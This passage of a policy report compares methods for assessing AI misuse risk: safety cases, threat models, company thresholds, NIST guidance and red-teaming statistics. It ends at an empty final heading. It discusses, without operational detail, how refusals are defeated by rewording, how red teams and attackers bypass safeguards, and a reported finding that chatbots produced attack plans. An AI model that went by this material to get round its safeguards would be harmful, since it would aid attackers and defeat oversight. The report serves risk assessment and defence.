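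Expected damage was higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best models of October 2025 than when they had no real help from AI. Amateur phishing increased most. Damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but this may be due more to the method than to the attacks. Nine human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the others, Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts, a technique they explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the most damaging outcomes and lowered the average.

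In the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Jackson and colleagues also point out that it is somewhat circular to ask a language model how dangerous language models are.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They counted only economic damage and assumed attackers could use all of a model's abilities, so the results describe a model without effective safeguards. They suggest a later version could multiply the total by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which the first two branches of the event tree provide. Extending the method to biological weapons would be harder, because MITRE ATT&CK has no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

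### Safety cases

All these methods produce evidence, but someone still has to explain why the evidence justifies releasing the model. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them.

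A safety case has four parts. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which people will use it. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims which, if true, would show that the system meets it. The evidence supports those claims.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that would be dangerous without its safeguards. The scope is an assistant running on the developer's own servers, and the attackers are novices with less than $30,000. The objective is to keep the expected harm from misuse below a fixed threshold. The argument has three main claims:

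- The assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to large-scale harm.
- The risk from that route will stay below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will remain in place.

Most of the evidence concerns the second claim. The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. It then pays a red team, people who attack a system to test it, to get answers to those requests. The red team may use any method available to a novice, including buying tricks on the black market. The developer records how long each member takes to get each answer and adds time for the accounts an attacker would have lost.

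The next step turns that time into an estimate of risk. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year (a), the damage from a success (D), the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend (f), and the chance of success after a given time (p). The expected annual harm is:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

This multiplies the chance of success after each length of time by the share of attackers who would persist that long, adds up the results, and scales the total by the number of attempts and the damage. The safeguards affect p. If a novice without safeguards in the way would make r requests at a rate of Q a day, and getting past the safeguards for all of them takes an additional time E(r), then:

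p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q

Novices who persist get just as far, but later, and others give up before then. The developer calculates the assistant's uplift as the harm people would do with it minus the harm the same people would do without it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten novices a year try. With an unprotected assistant, each needs 100 days to reach a 2% chance of success, and 40% would persist that long. That gives 10 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.08 successes a year. If the red team's results imply that the safeguards would add another 100 days, and only 5% of novices would persist for 200, the figure falls to 0.01. If the novices would manage 0.004 successes a year without an assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.006.

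Treating a safeguard as a delay is more realistic than treating it as something that either holds or fails, as an event tree does, because real attackers can keep trying. The weakness is that someone might publish a method that lets everyone get round the safeguards, which would remove the extra 100 days and return the figure to 0.08.

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, and require the developer to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In their simulation of such a collapse, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, since novices still needed time to prepare an attack. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for an attack that took only a few days, and leave that problem open.

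The paper calls its calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It rests on six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". Two of them are that each attempt is independent of the others and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. Several claims, including the claim that only one route to harm matters, are supported only by "expert assessment". If the experts have missed a route, even careful measurement of the safeguards on the known route will not reveal it.

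Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly, from a safety engineering perspective, that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write theirs for a finished model, to justify deploying it. An aircraft is safe because its designers made careful choices throughout, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

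The example by Clymer and colleagues meets part of this criticism, because testing continues for as long as the assistant is in use. But the example starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities. It does not cover whether the developer should have removed hazardous biology from the training data, which might have been a more reliable protection than a filter.

### Does this work against an attacker?

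The main objection to using these methods to assess misuse risk is that a failure rate means little when attackers adapt and there is no record of past disasters to learn from.

No one can compare predictions of AI-assisted catastrophes with real ones, as flood modelers can with floods, because none has happened. Jackson and colleagues concede that a risk model nobody has compared with real outcomes "cannot be shown to be valid", and that the model's purpose is to avoid those outcomes.

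Adaptation may be the more serious problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing gang whose first 100 attempts fail. The gang learns from those failures, so an analyst who assumes the 101st attempt has the same chance of success as the first will underestimate the danger. In the event tree above, suppose one attacker finds a method that always defeats both safeguards and posts it online. All ten attempts then reach the final branch, and the expected number of successes rises a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.2 a year, even though the model has not changed.

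One reply from people who build quantitative models is to measure safeguards against people who adapt, as Clymer and colleagues do by paying a red team to keep looking for new methods. This helps only if the red team is at least as skilled and persistent as the real attackers, which is more plausible when the attackers are lone novices than when they work for a government's weapons programme.

Another reply is that comparisons can be useful even when the totals are wrong. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage, yet the same safeguard might reduce it most in both. In the event tree, making the safeguards independent cuts the risk by four-fifths whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. Analysts can also vary each input to see which guesses most affect the result. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree,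 which is difficult when one company calls a risk "low" and another calls it "moderate".

Some critics think AI companies should quantify risk more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one such critique, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, as the views of its authors. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examined five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

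Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks list known dangers without estimating the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. The critics would accept that omission only if the company could show the risk was below some stated figure. They also fault companies for assuming a model can do no more than it did in tests, when users may later get it to do more.

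Their wider argument is about superintelligence, which they expect to end in disaster, but these points also apply to misuse. The modellers agree with much of the criticism, and one of the critics, Joe Rogero, helped write the probabilistic framework described above. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that a company that measures only capabilities cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

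Touzet and colleagues, who model risk, are more cautious about numbers and warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for a language model, because its developers do not understand its inner workings well enough.

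Collman and colleagues would still prefer a guess to no number, as long as the company updates it. That seems right for known routes to harm, where outsiders can challenge each step. It is less convincing for unknown dangers, where there are no steps to examine and, as the critics themselves say, companies have strong incentives to play down the risk.

Current risk models cover only some of the possible attacks, so participants in the workshop thought that many of them in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A developer deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release needs an upper bound. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to add safeguards or delay release, but a low one may only mean that the analysts have not thought of the route an attacker would take.

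## What does security practice add?

Security specialists try to find an attacker's route before the attacker does. AI companies adapted their threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Attackers may be intelligent, but they have limited money, skill and patience. Much of security practice is working out those limits and how a new tool would change them.

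### How a threat model works

A threat model describes the steps one kind of attacker would take to cause one kind of harm. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the American standards agency, calls this a "threat profile". NIST asks developers to record who the attacker is, which tasks the attacker must complete, how much the AI model would help with each, and what harm would follow. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government, for example, would put a model that discovers software flaws to different uses.

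The description of the attacker covers intent, skill and resources. A disgruntled student may want to kill many people but not know how, while a vaccine manufacturer has the skill and equipment but no wish to hurt anyone. Assessors look for people who have the intent but lack skill or resources, because a model might supply what they lack.

Suppose a biological attack takes four steps, all of which must succeed, and a model helps only with the laboratory work. These percentages are invented:

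| Chance of success | Lone novice | Skilled group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting materials | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Laboratory work, without and with the model | 1% → 10% | 40% → 50% | 95% → 95% |
| Delivery | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Whole attack, without and with the model | 0.02% → 0.2% | 7.2% → 9% | 76% → 76% |

The model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed, the group a quarter more likely and the state no more likely. Laboratory work stops most of the novice's attempts. Help that made planning certain to succeed would only double the novice's chances, while help that made the laboratory work certain to succeed would multiply them by a hundred. The state already employs experts, and if it doesn't attack, the reason is probably fear of retaliation, which the model doesn't reduce.

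But the ratios can be misleading. The model raises the chance of success per attempt by 1.8 percentage points for the skilled group and by only 0.18 for a novice. If ten novices try for every skilled group that does, the model adds the same number of expected attacks from each. An assessor therefore needs to know how many attackers of each kind there are, which is usually harder to find out than what the model can do.

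The number of attempts may also change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of an attack. If a chatbot makes a project look feasible, someone who would otherwise have given up at the planning stage may carry on, adding to the number of attempts.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies similar reasoning to people with science degrees, drawing on past cases and expert estimates. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of these graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. It also enables them to design a worrying plan of attack, which they would need as well as the pathogen.

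A model cannot help attackers overcome every bottleneck. NIST notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real danger far more than anything a model can explain, and that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than the model. Cyberattacks have fewer such obstacles, since most of the work happens on computers and a capable agent could do much of it. A novice with such an agent might overcome several bottlenecks at once.

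### The Forum's thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum finds growing agreement that safety frameworks should cover three kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. The first two are mainly about misuse and have precedents to study. Dangerous autonomous behaviour has no precedent, and much of that risk concerns models acting against their developers' intentions.

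For biology, the companies have largely settled on one type of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a shared "non-expert uplift" threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Companies differ more on stronger attackers. These were their thresholds in May 2025, in abbreviated form:

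| Company | Less skilled attackers | Experts and states |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert can reliably make and use a CBRN weapon | None listed |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic science or technical background | Substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme |
| Google DeepMind | Significant help for a poorly resourced attacker, greatly increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | None listed |
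| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill can carry out complex biological work | None listed |
| Microsoft | "High" if a medium-skilled person gets meaningful help with a known threat, "critical" if a low-skilled person does | "High" for help with a novel threat, "critical" if that threat is highly dangerous |
| OpenAI | "High" if a novice gets meaningful help with a known threat | "Critical" if an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat |

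The labels are not entirely consistent between developers. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's "medium-skilled" person has, for example, a science or engineering education, so the same person could fit both labels. Nearly all the thresholds also depend on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum concedes that this leaves developers to judge how much help is too much.

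The Forum also considered thresholds based on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, and on risk itself, which captures the danger directly but is hard to estimate. Ability is a better indicator of danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk. To check whether a model has crossed the ability threshold, the Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether it helps significantly more than other resources with generating ideas, acquiring materials, design, release or independent research. Crossing the threshold should lead to more assessment or stronger safeguards, because someone with the information would still need a laboratory.

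An attacker can choose among models, so one company's safeguards may just send that person to a competitor. OpenAI's framework therefore allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar clause. The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer influences how much protection the others provide.

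### NIST's draft guidance

The NIST guide, known officially as NIST AI 800-1, covers misuse from threat modelling to public reporting. It is voluntary, and it counts only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. It has seven objectives:

1. **Identify possible misuse.** Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from similar models already in use, writes threat profiles, and estimates the likelihood and impact of each.
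2. **Plan.** The developer matches each expected ability to safeguards and decides what to do if they prove inadequate.
3. **Protect the model from theft.**
4. **Measure the risk.** The developer tests the model's abilities and has a red team attack the safeguards.
5. **Reduce the risk before deployment.** The developer estimates the residual risk, then limits or delays the release if it is too high.
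6. **Monitor and respond.** The developer watches for abuse, prepares for incidents, rewards people who report flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith.
7. **Disclose.** The developer publishes regular reports and shares verified cases of misuse.

For each practice, NIST lists records that would show whether a company had followed it. These could help an auditor, since a company can easily say that it "considered" a threat. Starting early also leaves time to keep dangerous biological data out of training.

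NIST's AI Safety Institute published the first draft of its guidelines on managing misuse risk in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. Days after the second, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*, a timeline of the project, ends with the close of public comments in March 2025. A note added in March 2026 to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still treated the second draft as current. American developers thus have a detailed government checklist, but it is still a draft and following it is voluntary.

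### What a red team can prove

A red team that gets past a safeguard has shown that people with its skills, time and access can do so. If it fails, the developer has learned only that this team did not succeed under these conditions.

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate 300 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. An attacker who made another 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. These calculations assume that attackers try the same sorts of things as the red team, but attackers may have better ideas.

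Most of NIST's advice on red-teaming is meant to make a red team's failure stronger evidence that real attackers would fail too. The team should have relevant expertise, independence from the developer and an incentive to succeed. It should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should waive any terms of service and drop any legal threats that might hold it back. If real attackers would have more time or money, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or breaking a complex task into parts.

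Red teams can't attempt a real attack, so they work on a safer substitute. NIST says the substitute should be at least as easy as the real attack. If a skilled team fails at an easier task, an attacker would probably struggle with the real one, but failure at a harder task reveals almost nothing about the attack. Testers also need to try the model without its safeguards, or they may credit a filter with blocking help that the model could never have given.

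NIST describes current safeguards as often "brittle", since rewording a request may be enough to defeat a trained refusal. It suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before deployment and the risk they anticipate in the real world, where attackers may keep finding ways around the safeguards. The margin should be larger for severe or uncertain harms, but NIST does not say how large, so a company could follow this advice with almost any margin.

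### Stolen weights

NIST separates unauthorised use, such as a customer using prompts to bypass a model's refusals, from unauthorised access, such as a thief copying its weights. A misuse assessment has to include both, because red-team results for refusals and filters do not apply to a stolen copy.

Theft also changes which attackers matter. In the table of invented percentages, the state gained nothing from the model, so an assessor might have left the state out. But states are among those best able to steal weights. If a stolen copy then leaked, every novice could have a model without safeguards. Suppose the safeguards are otherwise perfect and keep a novice's chance of success at 0.02%, but there is a 5% chance that a leaked copy is available and raises it to 0.2%. The average chance is then 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 0.2% = 0.029%, about 45% higher than without the leak risk.

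NIST recommends estimating the chance of theft by considering who would want the model and how capable they are, and by hiring testers to try to break in. The possible thieves include employees, who might steal the weights or help someone else steal them. Developers can restrict which staff have access, require two people to approve access, and block unusually large transfers of data. NIST also advises against developing a model whose safety depends on secrecy until the risk of theft is low enough, and recommends stopping development if the risk later becomes too high.

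### Criticism of the draft

NIST acknowledges that misuse depends on attackers' motives and society's defences as well as on the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society thought the first draft did not fully apply this idea. Their joint comments argued that even a chemical attack or a cyberattack cannot be understood without considering the attackers, what motivates them and the communities they hurt. The two groups wanted developers to consult social scientists, advocacy groups and likely targets throughout a model's life. Epidemiologists, for instance, could explain how a biological threat might spread, and help weigh preventing weapons against educating the public.

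Accounting for how vulnerable the target is would improve a threat model. The same pathogen would do more damage where hospitals are weak, and an assessor who looked only at the AI model would miss that.

The two groups also objected to NIST's exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination (the tendency of models to state falsehoods). Their best evidence concerns other kinds of misuse, such as sexual deepfakes, which mostly target women. Discrimination is less obviously relevant to whether a novice can make a weapon, but hallucination clearly matters, because novices are less able than experts to notice when a model's laboratory advice is wrong. An assessor who ignored such errors would overestimate how much the model helps novices.

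Commenters from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford, wanted NIST to concentrate on the most dangerous models. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the size NIST described, few, if any, of which posed serious risks. They recommended stricter practices for the most capable models, including a safety framework and a safety case, and lighter ones for the rest. They also suggested extending parts of the guidance to specialised biological design tools, which can be dangerous without being general-purpose.

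Schuett and colleagues opposed deciding on deployment by comparing estimated risk with a fixed limit. Like most companies, they preferred thresholds based on a model's abilities and adequate safeguards. CDT and Data & Society asked for clearer guidance on how developers should decide what risk to tolerate, and for more transparency about how they do it. SIIA, a software trade association, also thought misuse risk was hard to measure. It concluded, more conveniently for its industry, that NIST should label some practices "aspirational" where it could not provide technical guidance.

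The second draft adopts some of this. It links expected abilities to safeguards, calls for red teams with relevant expertise and varied perspectives, and mentions physical security, which Schuett and colleagues had wanted. Each developer still chooses its own risk tolerance.

### Testing threat models against real attackers

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tries to make threat models testable. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the mistakes that allowed it. The researchers examined how errors by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They wrote two hypothetical scenarios and made nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

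Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident to involve either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or a closed one with poor safeguards. The study's threshold for a major incident is the same as California's.

The prediction can be tested fairly only if someone rates the safeguards of closed models before an attack, because almost any closed model's safeguards will look poor after a successful one. If the attacker used a closed model whose safeguards independent testers had rated highly, Casper and the developers who had relied on those ratings would both be wrong.

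A different gap is that most biological thresholds concern a lone novice, while organised groups with experienced fighters, such as the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, already use AI. Antonia Juelich, another of the study's researchers, interviewed former Boko Haram members in 2025 and 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that it has become part of both combat and daily operations. The interviews are better evidence of what attackers do than any laboratory test, though former members' recollections cannot establish how many more people the group killed because it used AI.

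Juelich also describes an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings. This red-team result is strong evidence that the chatbots' safeguards can fail, but weaker evidence of uplift, because a would-be bomber might find a workable plan elsewhere.

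Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as CBRN weapons and hire terrorism experts. Companies can reply that people have long made bombs without AI, and that a bomb cannot spread like an epidemic. But a bombing in a crowded place could easily kill more than 50 people. California's law would still not count a chatbot's help with planning it as a catastrophic risk, because the weapon is not CBRN and a human carries out the attack. The Belfer predictions would not cover it either.

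Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the feared attacks are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both views are compatible with Juelich's findings. Chatbots are cheap and easy to adapt, so terrorists' past preference for such technology is a reason to expect them to use AI for propaganda and ordinary attacks before they use it for a biological one.

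History is a poor guide to attacks that no one has yet tried. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes systematically generating and refining imagined catastrophes to find dangers that analysts have missed. NIST more modestly recommends that developers draw on real cases and add new threat profiles as misuse comes to light. Members of Boko Haram said they had been using AI for years before Juelich interviewed them.

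## Where do the three approaches disagree about the same model?

Suppose a developer has finished an AI model and found that releasing it would carry two risks. The case and its numbers are invented.

Risk A is a biological attack that kills a million people. Releasing the model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year, and nobody can say in advance who would die. Risk B is extortion. A gang has stolen the files of 20,000 patients from a chain of clinics but has nobody to read them. The model could read every file, pick out each patient's most damaging secret and write a convincing threat, so the gang is almost certain to use it. The clinics have current addresses for most of the patients.

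A's expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody would die. The chance of the attack happening within ten years is only about 1 in 1,000. B would harm thousands of people in its first year, and the developer would probably hear about it within weeks.

### Three assessments

A human rights assessor would put A first because it would kill a million people, and nothing could restore them. B violates the patients' privacy and may damage their health and finances, but the gang's victims could at least get their money back. The developer would still have to deal with B, and the OECD's guidance would let the developer start with either risk.

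A safety engineer would start with rates. A is far worse than B in expected deaths, but the two are closer in money. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the decision-making guide of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used a benchmark of about £1 million in 2001 for the value of preventing one death. At that value, A's 100 expected deaths a year cost £100 million. B costs the same if the average harm to each patient, including distress, is worth £5,000, and more if the harm is worth more. HSE stresses that its benchmark is neither the worth of a real person's life nor suitable compensation for losing it, and it favours higher values for risks to which people are especially averse. The benchmark does help in valuing safeguards. A filter that halved A would prevent 50 expected deaths a year and be worth at least £50 million a year.

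A security specialist would address B sooner because its attackers are closer to being ready. They already have the motive and the files, and lack only what the model supplies, while A's attackers are rarer and would still need a laboratory. But A determines how well the developer must guard the model's weights, because a stolen copy would have no filter.

Many frontier safety frameworks borrow heavily from security but could still leave B out. The extortion would also fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk unless it seriously injured more than 50 people or cost the patients more than $50,000 each on average.

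| | Human rights | Safety engineering | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk comes first? | A, as the graver and less reparable | A by expected deaths, possibly B by cost | B for immediate action, A for protecting the weights |
| Evidence needed | A credible path to harm, and the views of patients and independent experts | Attack rates and safeguard failure rates | Attackers' motives and skills, and red-team results |
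| Advice to the developer | Prevent both harms, or hold the model back | Add safeguards until the next one is grossly disproportionate in cost | Block the likely routes, watch for abuse and keep testing |
| What it could miss | How likely A is, and how well a filter works | Attackers who adapt, and harms with no obvious price | What victims need, and harms below a framework's threshold |

### Is there already a standard for this?

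Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that human rights standards already supply much of what AI companies are trying to invent. Human rights treaties list what can go wrong for people, and courts and UN bodies have spent decades working out what each right covers. The Guiding Principles add a process that a developer, a hospital and a bank can all use, so companies that build AI and companies that deploy it can compare their findings. The paper criticises the EU's Digital Services Act for requiring online platforms to assess risks to such things as public health separately from risks to rights, when the right to health already covers public health.

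With this list, an assessor would record A under the right to life and B under privacy, and could not drop B for being too small. But the paper bases its ten insights on professional experience. They passed a "repetition test", meaning that experts repeatedly found themselves giving the same advice. Passing this test does not show that companies that take the advice do less harm. Most of the authors worked at Google, which also funded the first author's work.

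*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from engineering standards instead and identifies where AI developers depart from them. Established practice is to compare the likelihood and severity of a harm with a limit set beforehand. Developers' capability thresholds indicate that a harm is possible, but often don't account for the attackers and circumstances that make it more or less likely. Developers also often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires, and tend to judge each risk separately, with no stated rule for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable.

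Capability thresholds are especially weak at catching harms to people's rights that a performance test does not reveal. A test might show that the invented model summarises medical files very well, which is what an honest clinic would want.

The two papers therefore identify the same gap, but a list of rights would fill only part of it. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as risk estimates, even rough qualitative ones. The list would bring B into the assessment without establishing how much of B, or of A, is tolerable.

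### Can low likelihood excuse grave harm?

The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to interpreting the Guiding Principles, says that low probability alone does not justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Whether a company may delay addressing a harm depends largely on whether it could remedy the harm later, which it could not do for A.

Taken literally, the rule would put A first even if its probability were 1 in 10 billion a year, which works out to one expected death every 10,000 years. At that probability, an engineer would sensibly move on to B.

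Engineers' limits can go wrong in the opposite direction. Ziosi and colleagues report that in Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Model A is expected to kill 100 people a year. If its victims could be anywhere among the world's eight billion people, each person's added risk would be 1 in 80 million a year, which is 80 times smaller than the broadly acceptable level.

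British regulators avoid this result by judging societal risk, the chance of many deaths at once, separately from the risk to each individual. The tolerable frequency usually falls as the possible death toll rises. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, tells operators to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost".

American aviation standards give a rough idea of how strict such a limit might be for A. A failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A's probability is about 1 in 88 million per hour, over ten times as high, and the attack would kill thousands of times as many people as most plane crashes.

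In practice, nobody would know A's probability this precisely. If it could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the expected toll could be anywhere from 1,000 deaths a year to one. HSE accepts that such uncertainty may justify concentrating more on the consequences than on the likelihood. For a risk like A, the engineer's ranking would then be close to the human rights ranking.

### Can benefits to some offset risks to others?

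Suppose the model would also speed up drug development and save 500 lives a year. A cost-benefit analyst could subtract A's 100 expected deaths and report a gain of 400 lives. The United Nations guide rejects this sort of subtraction, saying there is "no equivalent of a carbon off-set" for harm to human rights.

Allison-Hope and colleagues agree but add that large benefits can support a decision to go ahead if the company still deals with the harms. The developer could therefore cite the 500 lives as a reason to release the model, but not as a reason to leave out a filter or ignore the patients.

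Safety engineers use both fixed limits and rules that allow trade-offs. HSE describes an "equity-based" criterion, under which everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection and a risk above the limit is unacceptable "whatever the benefits". A "utility-based" criterion compares costs with benefits. Another established principle, "globally at least equivalent", can allow a greater risk in one place if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere.

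Offsetting is easier to defend when the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit. If the new drugs reached everyone equally, they would cut each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 16 million, while A would raise it by 1 in 80 million, so nearly everyone would be safer. But a drug that saves a stranger does not compensate the clinics' patients for their loss of privacy. The objection to offsetting is therefore stronger for B, even though A is the more severe risk.

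Even for A, the argument depends on drugs reaching poor countries as readily as rich ones, which they seldom do. It also depends on guesses about how many lives would be saved and lost. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty, although some AI companies' frameworks refer to it.

### A person, a system or an attack

People using the three approaches also count different things. If three gangs each threaten the same patient, a human rights assessor counts one person whose rights need protecting, a security specialist counts three attacks, and an engineer counts three failures of one system. A developer that reported only the number of blocked attacks could show steady improvement while the same few hundred patients kept receiving threats.

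Ziosi and colleagues explain that in cybersecurity, "threat model" traditionally covers threats to a system, while AI developers sometimes use it for threats the system poses to others. A team using the traditional meaning could protect the model's weights thoroughly without ever considering the people the model could harm.

Allison-Hope and colleagues use "system" more broadly, to include all the companies and services involved in a problem. They point out that when an energy company sells a fossil fuel asset, it only moves the climate risk to the buyer. In the same way, a developer that withholds a model may achieve little if a competitor releases an equivalent.

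Suppose five companies have models like this one. If each model attracts its own attackers, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 500 expected deaths, though each company correctly reports only 100. If the same few attackers choose among the five models, the combined risk may stay near 1 in 10,000. Each company could then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, and only a joint decision would help. A company cannot tell which case applies by assessing only its own model. Under human rights standards, each company is answerable for its own contribution in both cases.

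Joint action is easier against B. Online platforms already share information about terrorists who move between services, and AI developers could likewise share signs of the gang's activity.

### Who sets the acceptable level?

In American aviation, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen, but frontier AI developers mostly set their own limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers, governments and other groups set these limits together.

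Involving the public can change the decision as well as make it more legitimate. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in England in 1993, British regulators consulted on a licensing system for companies that run such activities. The public wanted licensing even though the historical risk of death was low and the government normally reserved licensing for dangers like explosives and nuclear plants. The system took effect in 1996. HSE suggests that society expects an especially high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people.

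The correction was reasonable if the experts' figures had left out something important, such as parents' trust in an activity centre. But it may also show how strongly people respond to deaths they have read about. In the invented case, that response would favour the patients, who can complain to a newspaper, over people who don't know they would be victims of an epidemic.

Whoever sets the limit also needs the power to enforce it. Allison-Hope and colleagues criticise risk management that aims only at "getting to yes", and say the process must also allow "getting to no".

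### Should the findings be public?

Under the Guiding Principles, a company whose work could do severe harm should report formally on how it deals with that harm, in enough detail for outsiders to judge its response. It does not have to publish every problem it finds, and its reports should not endanger the people affected. The United Nations guide's main example is retaliation against someone who complains, but the exception also applies to A, because a report listing the questions its filter failed to catch could help someone kill the people the filter was meant to protect.

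A security specialist would want to give those details only to people who could fix the filter, while an engineer would want outsiders to see enough to check the claimed failure rate. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest a compromise in which companies can leave details of vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable bodies can see them.

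The compromise works less well for B. The United Nations guide says that people who need to know about a danger for their own safety should hear about it directly and quickly, without having to ask. Patients who expected a threat could warn their families or contact the police before paying. But a warning to 20,000 people would not stay secret, so the gang might learn from it that the model suits its purpose. The gang would probably learn this anyway by trying the model, which strengthens the case for warning the patients. The guide also cautions companies against using general fears of this kind as an excuse for secrecy.

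### Can the approaches work together?

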